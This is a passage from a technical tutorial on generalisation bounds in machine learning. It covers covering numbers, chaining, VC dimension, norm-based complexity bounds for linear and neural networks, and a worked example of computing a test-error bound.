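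The direct route saves a factor of about 2 here as well. In *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, Sutherland (2025) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the models in the cover and bounds the worst gap by

(1/√(2n)) [ ΛB + M √( ln(1/δ) + (d/2) ln(72n) ) ].

For the same example this comes to 0.09, including the allowance for an unrepresentative sample.

### How M competes with ΛB

The complexity term scales with the smaller of M, which limits how much the losses can vary across examples, and ΛB, which limits how much they can vary across models. The second limit holds because no model's loss on an example differs by more than ΛB from that of the model with all parameters zero.

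Suppose first that ΛB is 100 and M is 1, as with a steep ramp loss. With ε = B/√n, the first term would be 0.89. A cover 100 times finer reduces it to 0.009, while the second term rises only from 0.156 to 0.207. The total is about 0.22, compared with 0.17 when ΛB was 1. When ΛB is larger than M, the bound scales with M and depends on ΛB only logarithmically.

If ΛB is 0.01 instead, all models have nearly the same loss on any given example. We can subtract the loss of the zero-parameter model without changing the complexity, because that loss is a fixed function of z. The remaining losses lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so we can apply Massart's lemma with a range of only 0.02. The complexity term falls to about 0.003. The concentration term still depends on M, because an unrepresentative sample can distort the loss that all the models share.

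For logistic regression, ΛB and the range M both equal BC. The first equality holds because the loss has a slope of at most 1. We showed the second earlier for C = 1, where the scores lie between −B and B. Doubling the permitted size of the weights therefore doubles the whole bound.

### Using covers at every scale

Using a single cover gives a loose bound because it treats a very fine set of models as if their losses differed by as much as M. Models that are close together in the cover have nearly the same losses, so distinguishing between them should add much less to the bound.

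Chaining takes advantage of this. It starts with a coarse cover and halves the distance repeatedly, then reaches each model through a chain of ever closer approximations. Suppose that the root-mean-square size of each function on the sample is at most c, and let the jth cover have distance εⱼ = c/2ʲ and contain Nⱼ functions. Two consecutive approximations to the same function differ by at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ, and there are at most Nⱼ² possible steps between them. By Massart's lemma, these steps add at most

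3εⱼ √( 2 ln(Nⱼ²) / n ) = 6εⱼ √( ln Nⱼ / n )

to the complexity. The number of steps grows at finer scales, but their size shrinks much faster than the square root of the logarithm grows. Adding up the contributions and comparing the sum with an integral gives Dudley's entropy integral bound:

R_S(G) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √( ln N(u) ) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

N(u) is the size of the smallest cover at distance u, and the chain stops at a fineness ε that we choose. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* works through the proof. (One line bounds a squared distance by 3αⱼ² instead of 9αⱼ², but the next line uses the correct bound on the distance, 3αⱼ.) Sonoda and colleagues checked the inequality in Lean for complexity defined without an absolute value, and Zhang and colleagues checked a version for general sub-Gaussian processes.

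For d parameters, N(u) is at most (1 + 2ΛB/u)^d. The integral of √ln(1 + 2ΛB/u) remains finite all the way down to u = 0, so we can let ε go to zero. The sample size then appears only in the factor 1/√n, and the logarithm of n is gone. If ΛB = M, the result is

2R_S(G) ≤ 10.5 M √(d/n), approximately.

With 100 parameters, the integral gives a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.17 from the single cover. The integral has the better rate but a much larger constant, and with these constants it would give a smaller bound only with more than 10⁴⁵ examples. A single cover, preferably the direct version, is therefore the better choice for an engineer who wants a number for a parametric class. Dudley's bound is useful for showing that √(d/n) is the correct rate.

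Chaining improves the bound more for classes with infinitely many parameters, where ln N(u) can grow like a power of 1/u. If ln N(u) grows like 1/u, chaining bounds the complexity at order 1/√n, while the best single cover gives only order n^(−1/3).

### Counting labellings

A cover of the parameter space doesn't work for the 0-1 loss, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip a predicted label. But the Rademacher complexity depends only on the models' predictions at the n sample points, so models that label all n points identically count as one. Even an infinite class of binary classifiers can produce at most 2ⁿ labellings of the sample, and Massart's lemma holds with N replaced by the number of labellings the class can produce.

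A class shatters a set of points if it can give them every possible labelling. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size V of the largest set it can shatter. The class need not shatter every set of that size.

- Thresholds on the real line, which label a point 1 if it is at or above some value a, have V = 1. They can give one point either label, but can never label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0.
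- Discs in the plane have V = 3.
- Linear classifiers with d weights and no offset have V = d. An offset adds one more parameter and raises V to d + 1.

V can differ from the number of parameters. The classifier that labels x by the sign of sin(ax) has a single parameter a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

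Sauer's lemma (often called the Sauer–Shelah lemma) shows that once n exceeds V, the number of labellings stops growing exponentially. It is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, V) ≤ (en/V)^V,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. Sutherland derives this from a lemma of Pajor's, which states that a class produces at most as many labellings of a sample as there are subsets of the sample that it shatters, including the empty set. No shattered subset has more than V points, and the sum counts all subsets of that size or smaller. For thresholds the sum is n + 1, exactly the number that Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave for rays.

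Putting Sauer's lemma into Massart's gives, for 0-1 loss,

2R_S(G) ≤ √( 2V ln(en/V) / n ).

For V = 100 this is 0.17, and it falls below 1 only when n is more than about 5.4 times V. Chaining removes the logarithm here too, leaving a constant times √(V/n). Rebeschini shows in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining* that this works because the size of a cover at a given distance depends on V but not on n.

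### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units output max(0, x). Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers (L here is a number, not the test loss) lies between

c W L log(W/L) and C W L log W

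for some constants c and C. For practical networks, L is far smaller than W, so the two limits agree up to a constant factor. Earlier upper limits were of order W² and WL log W + WL². *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) cites the WL log W bound as an improvement on the quadratic one for networks of fixed depth.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one real-valued weight can store many labels. The 2017 lower bound uses a network whose inputs specify a weight and a position in its binary expansion. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers read the digit at that position. If 100 weights have 20 digits each, the digits can be chosen to produce any labelling of 2,000 inputs. More layers can read more digits, which explains the factor L. Networks whose hidden units output only two values have a VC dimension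 of order W log W, whatever their depth.

Real networks store their weights with limited precision, which bounds the number of points they can shatter. Shattering V points takes at least 2^V different models, and W weights of 32 bits each allow at most 2^(32W), so V is at most 32W, however deep the network is.

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,701 weights, counting biases. The explicit upper bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues gives a VC dimension of at most 3.9 million, while storing each weight in 32 bits limits it to 2.8 million. With the 3.9 million figure, the complexity term falls below 1 only with about 21 million examples. Their theorem also bounds the number of labellings directly, and using that bound reduces the number of examples needed to about 4.8 million. The union bound over 32-bit weights reduces it to just under 1 million.

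The union bound is the simplest of these methods and gives the best number, but it still requires about 11 examples per weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that many practical deep networks have far more parameters than examples, which makes VC bounds vacuous for these networks even when the networks predict well.

### Measuring weights instead of counting them

For linear models, the size of the weights can replace their number. Let H contain the predictors w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let every input have length at most C. For given signs, the score of w is

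(1/n) Σ sᵢ (w·xᵢ) = w·v, where v = (1/n) Σ sᵢxᵢ.

The best w points in the same direction as v and has length B, so its score is B‖v‖. The average length of v is at most the square root of its average squared length. When we expand the square, the product of any two different signs averages to zero, so only the terms ‖xᵢ‖² remain:

R_S(H) ≤ (B/n) √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) ≤ BC/√n.

For a K-Lipschitz loss, the complexity term is at most 2KBC/√n, which does not depend on the number of parameters d. Each random sign pushes v in a different direction, and the pushes largely cancel in any dimension. In the earlier example with d = 100 and ΛB = KBC = 1, this bound is 0.009, compared with 0.17 from the cover.

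The first of the two inequalities uses the actual lengths of the inputs, so a few very long ones have little effect on the bound. Sutherland uses it to cover Gaussian inputs, which have no maximum length. The expected complexity is then at most B/√n times the square root of E‖x‖². The full bound on the test loss still requires a finite M or one of the substitutes from the previous section.

### Which is smaller at d = 10,000

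Parameter counting gives a complexity of order M√(d/n), and the norm bound gives one of order KBC/√n. For a ramp loss with γ = 1, M and K are both 1, so the norm bound is smaller when BC is below about √d, which is 100 for d = 10,000.

With 50,000 examples, the VC bound for linear classifiers is 1.02, which is vacuous, while the norm bound is 0.09 for BC = 10 and reaches 1 at BC = 112. With 1 million examples, the VC bound falls to 0.33, and the norm bound is 0.02 for BC = 10, 0.2 for BC = 100 and a vacuous 2 for BC = 1,000. The two bounds are then equal when BC is about 168. The VC bound also has the advantage of applying to the training error itself, which is never higher than the training ramp loss.

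The weight vector must have length 1/g to give a margin of 1 to an example at distance g from the decision boundary, so BC is C/g. In 10,000 dimensions, the norm bound is therefore smaller than the parameter-counting bound when most examples are further from the boundary than roughly 1% of the longest input's length. If the classes almost touch, the weights must be so large that the parameter-counting bound is smaller.

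With logistic loss, M is itself BC, so the cover gives a bound of BC √(d ln n / n). This is larger than the norm bound, BC/√n, by a factor of √(d ln n), or about 330 for d = 10,000 and n = 50,000.

The dimension can return through C, however. If each of 10,000 pixels has a value of +1 or −1, every input has length 100. BC is then below 100 only if B is below 1. A different way of measuring the weights can help here. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A and no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. A linear function on this set of weights is largest at a corner, where one weight is A or −A and all the others are zero. The class is then no more complex than its 2d corners, and Massart's lemma gives

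R_S(H) ≤ A √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

Sonoda and colleagues checked both linear bounds in Lean. If 25 of the 10,000 weights are 1 and the rest are 0, then A = 25 and B = 5. The bound with A is then about 111/√n and the bound with B is 500/√n, so the first is better for models that use few inputs. Norm bounds also exist for networks with hidden layers, but they depend on the weights of every layer.

### The methods compared

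The table gives upper bounds on the complexity term 2R_n(G), except for the two direct bounds, which also cover the concentration term. The numbers assume n = 50,000, M = 1, d = V = 100 and δ = 0.05. They also assume 32-bit parameters where the method counts models, and ΛB = 1, KBC = 1 or KA = 1 where these apply.

| Method | Assumptions | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massart's lemma | N models, any bounded loss | M √(2 ln N / n) | 0.30 |
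| Direct union bound | N models, any bounded loss | M √(ln(N/δ) / (2n)) | 0.15 |
| Single cover | d parameters in a ball of radius B, loss Λ-Lipschitz in the parameters | 2ΛB/√n + M √(2d ln(1 + 2√n) / n) | 0.17 |
| Single cover, direct | as above | [ΛB + M √(ln(1/δ) + (d/2) ln(72n))] / √(2n) | 0.09 |
| Dudley's integral | as above, with ΛB = M | about 10.5 M √(d/n) | 0.47 |
| VC dimension | 0-1 loss, VC dimension V | √(2V ln(en/V) / n) | 0.17 |
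| VC dimension with chaining | 0-1 loss, VC dimension V | constant × √(V/n) | depends on the constant |
| VC dimension, ReLU network | 0-1 loss, W weights, L layers | constant × √(WL log W / n) | depends on the constant |
| Length of the weight vector | linear model, ‖w‖ ≤ B, ‖x‖ ≤ C, K-Lipschitz loss | 2KBC/√n | 0.009 |
| Sum of absolute weights | linear model, sum at most A, input coordinates at most 1, K-Lipschitz loss | 2KA √(2 ln(2d) / n) | 0.03 |

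## Bounding the complexity of neural networks by the size of their weights

For a linear model, the length of the weight vector can replace the number of weights in the complexity term. Neural networks need something similar, because counting their weights gives a useful bound only when there are several examples per weight. A network with L layers (L alone is again a number, not the test loss) computes

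f(x) = W_L σ( W_{L−1} σ( … σ(W₁x) ) ).

Each W_j is a matrix of weights, and each of its rows holds the incoming weights of one unit. The activation σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bounds below measure the size of a matrix in three ways:

- The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.
- The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
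- The (2,1)-norm ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows.

The spectral norm of a matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, which is at most its (2,1)-norm. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, these norms are 1, 10 and 100.

### Peeling off the layers

We consider the class of networks with one output and ‖W_j‖_F ≤ B_j in every layer j, on inputs of length at most C. We write P for the product B₁B₂⋯B_L.

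The last matrix, W_L, is a single row. The network's score against the random signs is the dot product of W_L with (1/n) Σ sᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the output of the last hidden layer on example i. As with a linear model, the best choice of W_L makes this score B_L times the length of (1/n) Σ sᵢuᵢ.

Let uᵢ = σ(W_{L−1}tᵢ), where tᵢ comes from the layer below. The squared length of the sum is itself a sum of contributions, one from each unit. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, so its contribution scales with the squared length of those weights. If the total squared length of the weights is fixed, the sum is longest when all the weight goes to the unit that best matches the signs. A wide layer therefore matches noise no better than a single unit, so the bound does not depend on the width.

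Only the size of that unit's score matters, not whether it is positive or negative. As in the comparison of definitions earlier, allowing for the absolute value costs a factor of 2. The contraction lemma then removes σ, and what remains is 2B_{L−1} times the average length of (1/n) Σ sᵢtᵢ, to be maximised over the layers below. This has the same form as before with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives

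R_S(H) ≤ 2^(L−1) P C / √n.

For L = 1 this is the linear bound. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved a bound of this kind in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, usually quoted with a factor of 2^L. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) lists the bound with a factor of 4 per layer because that paper measures capacity on a squared scale, like the number of examples needed.

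### From 2^L to √L

The exponential factor looks like an artefact of the proof. In a network with one unit per layer, each layer after the first multiplies a nonnegative number by a constant and perhaps sets it to zero, so the whole network is equivalent to a single ReLU unit with rescaled weights. Its complexity depends on the product of the weights but not on the depth. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) use this example in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* to argue that a good bound should not grow with depth.

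The factor of 2 in a single peeling step is generally unavoidable, so they change what they peel. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the average best score is at most the average of the exponential. Peeling inside the exponential still doubles the average at each layer, but taking the logarithm at the end turns 2^L into L ln 2:

n R_S(H) ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λP²C²n/2 + PC√n.

The last two terms come from the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ, which averages at most C√n and rarely strays far above that. Choosing λ to balance the first two terms, just as in the proof of Massart's lemma, gives

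R_S(H) ≤ ( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) P C / √n.

For 20 layers, the factor in front of P falls from 524,288 to 6.3. The result requires inputs of limited length and an activation that behaves like ReLU (a slope of at most 1, and outputs that scale with the inputs). The margin γ appears only when the ramp loss is applied afterwards, which multiplies the complexity term by 1/γ.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on depth. A matrix has equal Frobenius and spectral norms only if it has rank one, in which case its output depends on its input only through a single number. If the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most P and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ, a very deep network must contain a layer close to rank one, and everything after that layer is nearly a function of one number. The resulting bound is of order PC √( ln(P/Γ) / √n ). It shrinks only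 like n^(−1/4), so with 50,000 examples it is smaller than the √L bound only if the network has more than about 224 ln(P/Γ) layers.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) improved the √L bound without that loss. The new bound is never worse, and it depends on depth only if the two norms nearly agree in almost all of the initial layers. The norms are far apart in a wide layer that stretches many directions by similar amounts. Networks made of such layers avoid the depth factor, but P is still a problem for them.

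### Spectral norms and margins

The Frobenius norm adds up the stretching in every direction, although a network can never stretch the difference between two inputs by more than the product of its spectral norms. This follows from a general rule that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*: when one function feeds into another, the limits on their slopes multiply. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound around this product. Define the spectral complexity of a ReLU network as

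R = ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ × [ Σ_j ( ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖₂,₁ / ‖W_j‖ )^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The W_j⁰ are reference matrices that the engineer fixes before seeing the data. Zero is a simple choice, and the identity suits networks whose layers make small changes to their input. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( C R ln(w) / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ),

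where w is the largest width and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The bound holds for any distribution of the examples and any number of classes, and the number of classes does not appear explicitly. The proof uses the ramp loss, so M = 1, and starts from the Rademacher bound with empirical complexity.

Dividing by γ makes sense only because R contains the norms. If we multiply the last layer by 10, every margin grows tenfold and no prediction changes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with γ but without the norms would be invalid, because rescaling could make it as small as we like. With zero reference matrices, R also grows tenfold, so R/γ stays the same.

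The proof covers the class with one finite set of matrices for each layer, instead of peeling off the layers. An error in one layer's output grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. Keeping layer j's share of the final error below ε_j requires a set whose size has logarithm about a_j²/ε_j², where a_j is proportional to ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ times the ratio ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖₂,₁/‖W_j‖. The numbers of matrices multiply across layers, so their logarithms add. If the errors must sum to ε, choosing ε_j proportional to a_j^(2/3) minimises the total at (Σ a_j^(2/3))³/ε², which explains the unusual exponents in R. Dudley's integral then converts the cover into a bound on the complexity.

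The covering argument avoids the factor 2^L, but the bound still depends on depth. When the reference matrices are zero, each ratio is at least 1, so the bracket in R is at least L^(3/2), as Golowich and colleagues note.

### What the products do to the number

The product of the spectral norms is 32 for five layers with a norm of 2 each, and about 3,300 for 20 layers with a norm of 1.5 each. In the second case, the sample size n must exceed 11 million before the product divided by √n falls below 1. Including the factor L^(3/2), which is 89 for 20 layers, raises the required sample size to about 88 billion.

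The other factors depend on the shape of the layers. Suppose the network has 100 inputs, hidden layers of 100 units and one output unit, and every hidden matrix stretches all directions equally. The table gives the number that multiplies C/√n in each bound on the complexity of the scores.

| Bound | 5 layers, spectral norm 2 | 20 layers, spectral norm 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms alone (not a valid bound) | 32 | 3,300 |
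| Spectral complexity R, without constants and logarithms | 26,000 | 28 million |
| Golowich and colleagues, √L | 1.2 million | 2 × 10²³ |
| Peeling, 2^(L−1) | 5.1 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |

With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is below 1 only if this number is below about 112γ/C. A large product does not by itself push the term above 1, because it also permits large margins. The scores can be as large as C times the product of the spectral norms, and if the margins were close to that limit, the ratio of C times the product to γ would be near 1. But margins that large would require each input, as it passes through the network, to lie near the direction that each layer stretches most. In practice, the margins can be far smaller. The norms can also grow with the sample size, as a later section describes.

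The product of the spectral norms also affects M if the engineer wants to bound the logistic loss, whose range equals the largest possible score. That score can be as large as C times the product. With C = 1, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the concentration term for the 20-layer network could reach 18, compared with 0.0055 for the ramp loss.

### How much a better proof could help

Some of the excess in these numbers comes from the proofs, but lower bounds on the complexity limit how much. Golowich and colleagues show that the class with Frobenius norms B₁, …, B_L can have a complexity of at least a constant times PC/√n, so their upper bound cannot be improved for this class, apart from the depth factor. If we limit only the spectral norms, the lower bound gains a factor of √w, so no proof can give a width-free bound from spectral norms alone.

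Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, prove a lower bound on the complexity of a related class. They measure each weight matrix by its largest row sum of absolute weights and limit the product of these sums to K. Since x = σ(x) − σ(−x), two ReLU units can pass on one input coordinate unchanged, so the class contains the function Kx_j/2 for every coordinate j. One such function and its negative already give a complexity of at least K/(2√2 √n) when the coordinates are +1 or −1. The upper bound for the same class is K √( 2(L + ln d) / n ), where d is the number of inputs. With five layers and 784 inputs, the upper bound is about 14 times the lower bound.

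These results concern the scores, and the losses can be less complex because the ramp loss flattens large scores. But the losses of a norm-limited class can still reach the maximum complexity. Suppose the n inputs have length C and are mutually perpendicular. Then for any labels, some linear function w·x with ‖w‖ = γ√n/C gives every example a margin of exactly γ. A network with two hidden units can compute it as σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x), with Frobenius norms that multiply to 2γ√n/C. A class that allows this product can produce every pattern of 0 and 1 ramp losses, so its complexity term is exactly 1.

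The √L bound for two-layer networks reaches 1 when the product is about 0.19γ√n/C. Even the best possible proof could therefore extend the useful range of products by a factor of at most 11. Going further requires either a smaller class of networks or information about the inputs beyond their length.

### Distance from initialisation

Gradient methods start from random weights and often stop close to them, so the final weights can be large even though training changed them little. The starting weights don't depend on the data, so we can legitimately define the class as all networks within some distance of them.

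The reference matrices in Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound already allow this, but the bound uses the (2,1)-norm, which can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of √m for a layer of m units. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, make the same objection to earlier bounds. Their bound uses the Frobenius distance but requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

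In April 2026, Lei and Xie published a sharper result in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. It covers networks with one hidden layer and any activation of limited slope. With one output, such a network computes Σ v_j σ(w_j·x), where the sum runs over the m hidden units. They measure it by the path norm of the distance from initialisation,

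κ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖,

where w_j⁰ is the starting value of w_j. A unit that has moved a long way matters little if its output weight is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most the Frobenius norm of the output weights times the Frobenius distance that the hidden weights have moved. It can be smaller by a factor of √m, for instance if only one of m equally weighted units has moved.

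The standard path norm, Σ |v_j| ‖w_j‖, is large before training begins. Lei and Xie use Kaiming initialisation, which draws each layer's weights from a normal distribution. The variance is usually 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, in which case the standard path norm starts at about 1.6√m for m hidden units. With 262,144 hidden units, it starts at about 820, while κ starts at 0.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the class in which the hidden weights move a Frobenius distance of at most R_W and the output weights have norm at most R_V. For ReLU and one output it states

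R_S(H) ≤ (R_V/n) √( Σ_j Σᵢ σ(w_j⁰·xᵢ)² ) + (κ_max/n) [ (2 + √5) √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) + c_m √‖Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ‖ ],

where κ_max is the largest value of κ in the class. The factor c_m grows like the square root of ln m. It is about 8 for 64 units and 12 for 262,144.

The first term is the complexity of a network whose hidden weights stay at their starting values. This is a linear model on fixed features, so the bound for linear models applies. The second term covers the changes, σ(w_j·x) − σ(w_j⁰·x). Earlier proofs factored the length of w_j out of the ReLU, but that doesn't work once the starting output is subtracted. Lei and Xie instead divide each change by the distance the unit's weights moved, which leaves a function whose slope is at most 1. They group these functions by distance, doubling the distance from one group to the next, and bound the complexity of each group separately. Taking the maximum over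 all units and groups adds only the logarithm in c_m. They handle units whose weights barely moved in a separate step, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

They also prove a lower bound for the same class:

R_S(H) ≥ (R_W − r₀) R_V √( Σ ‖xᵢ‖² ) / (4√2 n) + R_V √( Σ_j Σᵢ σ(w_j⁰·xᵢ)² ) / (2√2 n),

where r₀ is the length of the shortest starting vector w_j⁰ and R_W is at least r₀. The class contains networks that use only one hidden unit, which is enough to give the first term. The upper and lower bounds match up to a factor that is logarithmic in the width, although the abstract calls it constant. With 262,144 units the explicit constants can still differ by a factor of about 90, so a better proof could improve the number but not its dependence on R_W and R_V.

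Lei and Xie tested the bound on telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits (13,007 training images), and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs (10,000 training images). They scaled each image to length 1 and trained ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units (up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10), using five random seeds. The widest network has about 268 million weights, or more than 20,000 per training image. The bound, computed with all its constants for a ramp loss with γ = 1, stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets. None of the earlier bounds they computed did so in all settings.

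This is real progress for networks of that size, but the bound limits only the generalisation gap, so the engineer still has to add the training loss to bound the test error. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data, so these networks did not necessarily fit their data perfectly. In a two-class problem with equally common classes, a bound on the test error has to be below 0.5 to be informative, because guessing gives an error of 50%.

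The bound may also depend more on width than it appears to. Lei and Xie say that its first term does not grow with the width m under Kaiming initialisation, which is true if the variance of the hidden weights shrinks like 1/m. But the usual form of Kaiming initialisation sets the variance to 2/d, with d = 1,024 pixels here, and the term then grows like √(m/d). With the constants of the full bound, the term would contribute about 0.7 for the widest MNIST network.

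Lei and Xie leave open the extension to deeper and convolutional networks. Applying their result to a deep network by freezing all but the last two layers would be valid only if the frozen layers were trained on other data.

### Deep networks without rescaling

The path norm of a deep network is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output, then summing these products over all paths. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) uses it to separate two effects of depth: the repeated use of the activation and the multiplication of weights across layers. A later section covers how unstable the path norm can be in experiments.

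One construction starts from linear functions with bounded weights and builds each further layer from sums Σ v_k σ(f_k), where the functions f_k come from the previous layer and the absolute values of the v_k add up to at most 1. The norm of a function is the factor by which this class must be enlarged to contain it. For ReLU, this agrees with the path norm. For activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the construction first rescales the activation so that its slope stays close to 1. In many cases, the Rademacher complexity of the resulting classes grows only mildly with depth.

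For ReLU networks with a single input, depth hardly matters, because the class of networks with any number of layers is contained in a fixed enlargement of the class with one hidden layer. Deep networks can oscillate rapidly, but only if their norm is large. For example, the function 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the unit interval, and applying it k times gives 2^(k−1) peaks with slopes of size 2^k. If the weights on the input are at most 1, functions of norm 1 have slopes of at most 1, so the repeated function has norm at least 2^k. The oscillations depend on products of weights across layers, and the same products make the complexity bounds so large.

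### Residual networks and transformers

A residual layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (Huang, Sun and Wu, 2026) studies layers that map x to x + (T/L) [W σ(Vx + b) + c], where L is the number of layers, T is fixed and B limits the size of all weights. One such layer can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most about 1 + TB²/L, so L layers can increase it by a factor of at most exp(TB²), however large L is. The leading term of the paper's bound therefore doesn't depend on depth, and it shrinks like 1/√n.

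The depth L disappears because of the factor T/L, which ordinary residual networks do not have. Without it, the same argument gives (1 + B²)^L. Even with it, the leading term for ReLU contains exp(2TB²), which at T = 1 is about 7 when B = 1 and about 3,000 when B = 2. In our notation, the paper's concentration term is 8M √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ), where M is the largest loss that any network in the class can incur. M also depends on T and B.

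Huang and colleagues compare their result with an earlier bound by E, Ma and Wang, which uses a path norm for residual networks. Routes may skip the correction in any layer at no cost, and each correction they pass through counts with a factor of 2. Writing Q for this norm, the bound for one output is

2(Q + 1) ( 2√(2 ln(2d)) + 1 ) / √n + 2√( 2 ln(14/δ) / n ).

The bound does not depend explicitly on depth and requires no assumption about T/L, although Q can grow with depth. With 784 inputs and 50,000 examples, the bound is below 1 only if Q is below about 11.

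Transformers, the networks behind language models, pose a further difficulty for products of norms. Their attention layers replace each token's value with a weighted average over all tokens. The softmax function computes the weights in this average by turning a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Luo and colleagues show that the slope of softmax is at most 1/2, so softmax causes no trouble by itself. The difficulty is that each score is a product of two values that both depend on the input.

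Suppose that three tokens have the values R, 0 and −R, and that the score between two tokens is a times the product of their values. A small change in the middle token changes its output by 2aR²/3 + 1/3 times that change. This factor grows with R², so the slope of an attention layer has no bound that holds for all inputs. A norm bound for transformers therefore also needs a limit on the size of each attention layer's inputs. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, can provide this limit, but the limit then becomes another factor in the product.

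## Computing the bound for a trained model

Linear classifiers suit a full calculation because their complexity term has a simple formula, without the large products of norms that arise for deep networks. The order of the steps matters because the theorem covers only choices made before anyone sees the data.

1. Choose the loss and find its range M.
2. Choose the confidence parameter δ.
3. Write down the model class, or a list of classes with a share of δ for each.
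4. Train the model by any method.
5. Measure its training loss, and the norms that determine which class it belongs to.
6. Compute the complexity and concentration terms for that class, add them to the training loss, and compare the total with the largest possible loss and, for error rates, with the error rate of guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and that there are 50,000 training examples. The class contains the linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most 10. The loss is the ramp loss with γ = 1, so M = 1, and δ is 0.05. Then

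complexity term: 2 × 10 / √50,000 = 0.089

concentration term: √( ln 20 / 100,000 ) = 0.0055.

If the trained classifier has a training ramp loss of 0.05, its test error is at most 0.05 + 0.089 + 0.0055, or about 14.5%. The complexity term is 16 times the concentration term, so a smaller δ raises the bound only slightly. Lowering δ, the failure probability, to one in a million would add 0.006. But the engineer would need 4 million examples to bring the complexity term down to 0.01.

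Changing γ affects two of the three numbers. The next table uses a hypothetical classifier with a training error of 2% and plausible ramp losses for each γ.

| γ | Training ramp loss | Complexity term | Concentration term | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.179 | 0.0055 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.0055 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.0055 | 0.170 |

A larger γ raises the training ramp loss and lowers the complexity term, as in the earlier example with five photographs. Of the three values of γ used here, γ = 1 gives the lowest total.

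The engineer can sometimes get a tighter bound by measuring the inputs. If their root-mean-square length in the sample is 0.5, the empirical complexity is half as large, and the complexity term at γ = 1 falls to 0.045. Using the empirical complexity triples the concentration term to 0.016, but the bound still falls from 0.145 to 0.111.

### Choosing the norm and margin after training

Nobody knows before training that the weight vector will have a length of 10, or that γ = 1 will give the smallest total. The most common error in computing these bounds is to train first, measure the weight vector, and put its length into the formula as if it had been the limit from the start. Worrell, in *Margin Theory*, calls this a natural idea but explains that the guarantee makes sense only if one fixes the limit before drawing the sample. The margin γ must also be chosen beforehand, which Sutherland (2025),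 in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, finds "weird" because nobody would know what margin to expect without looking at the data.

The mistake resembles the one with the coin-tossers, except that the data now choose a class instead of a model. The bound for each class may fail on 5% of samples, and an engineer who picks the class after seeing the sample may pick one whose bound has failed. The remedy is also the same. With K classes on the list and a share of δ/K for each, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the concentration term becomes

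M √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

For linear classifiers, one list covers both the norm and the margin. Dividing the weight vector by γ divides every margin by γ and changes no predicted label, so only the ratio of norm to margin matters. Listing the limits 1, 2, 3, …, 100 on this ratio raises the concentration term from 0.0055 to 0.0087. The three rows of the table have ratios of 20, 10 and 5, which are all on the list, so the engineer may compute all three bounds after training and report the smallest. The smallest bound is now 0.148 instead of 0.145. A list of a million classes would raise the concentration term only to 0.013.

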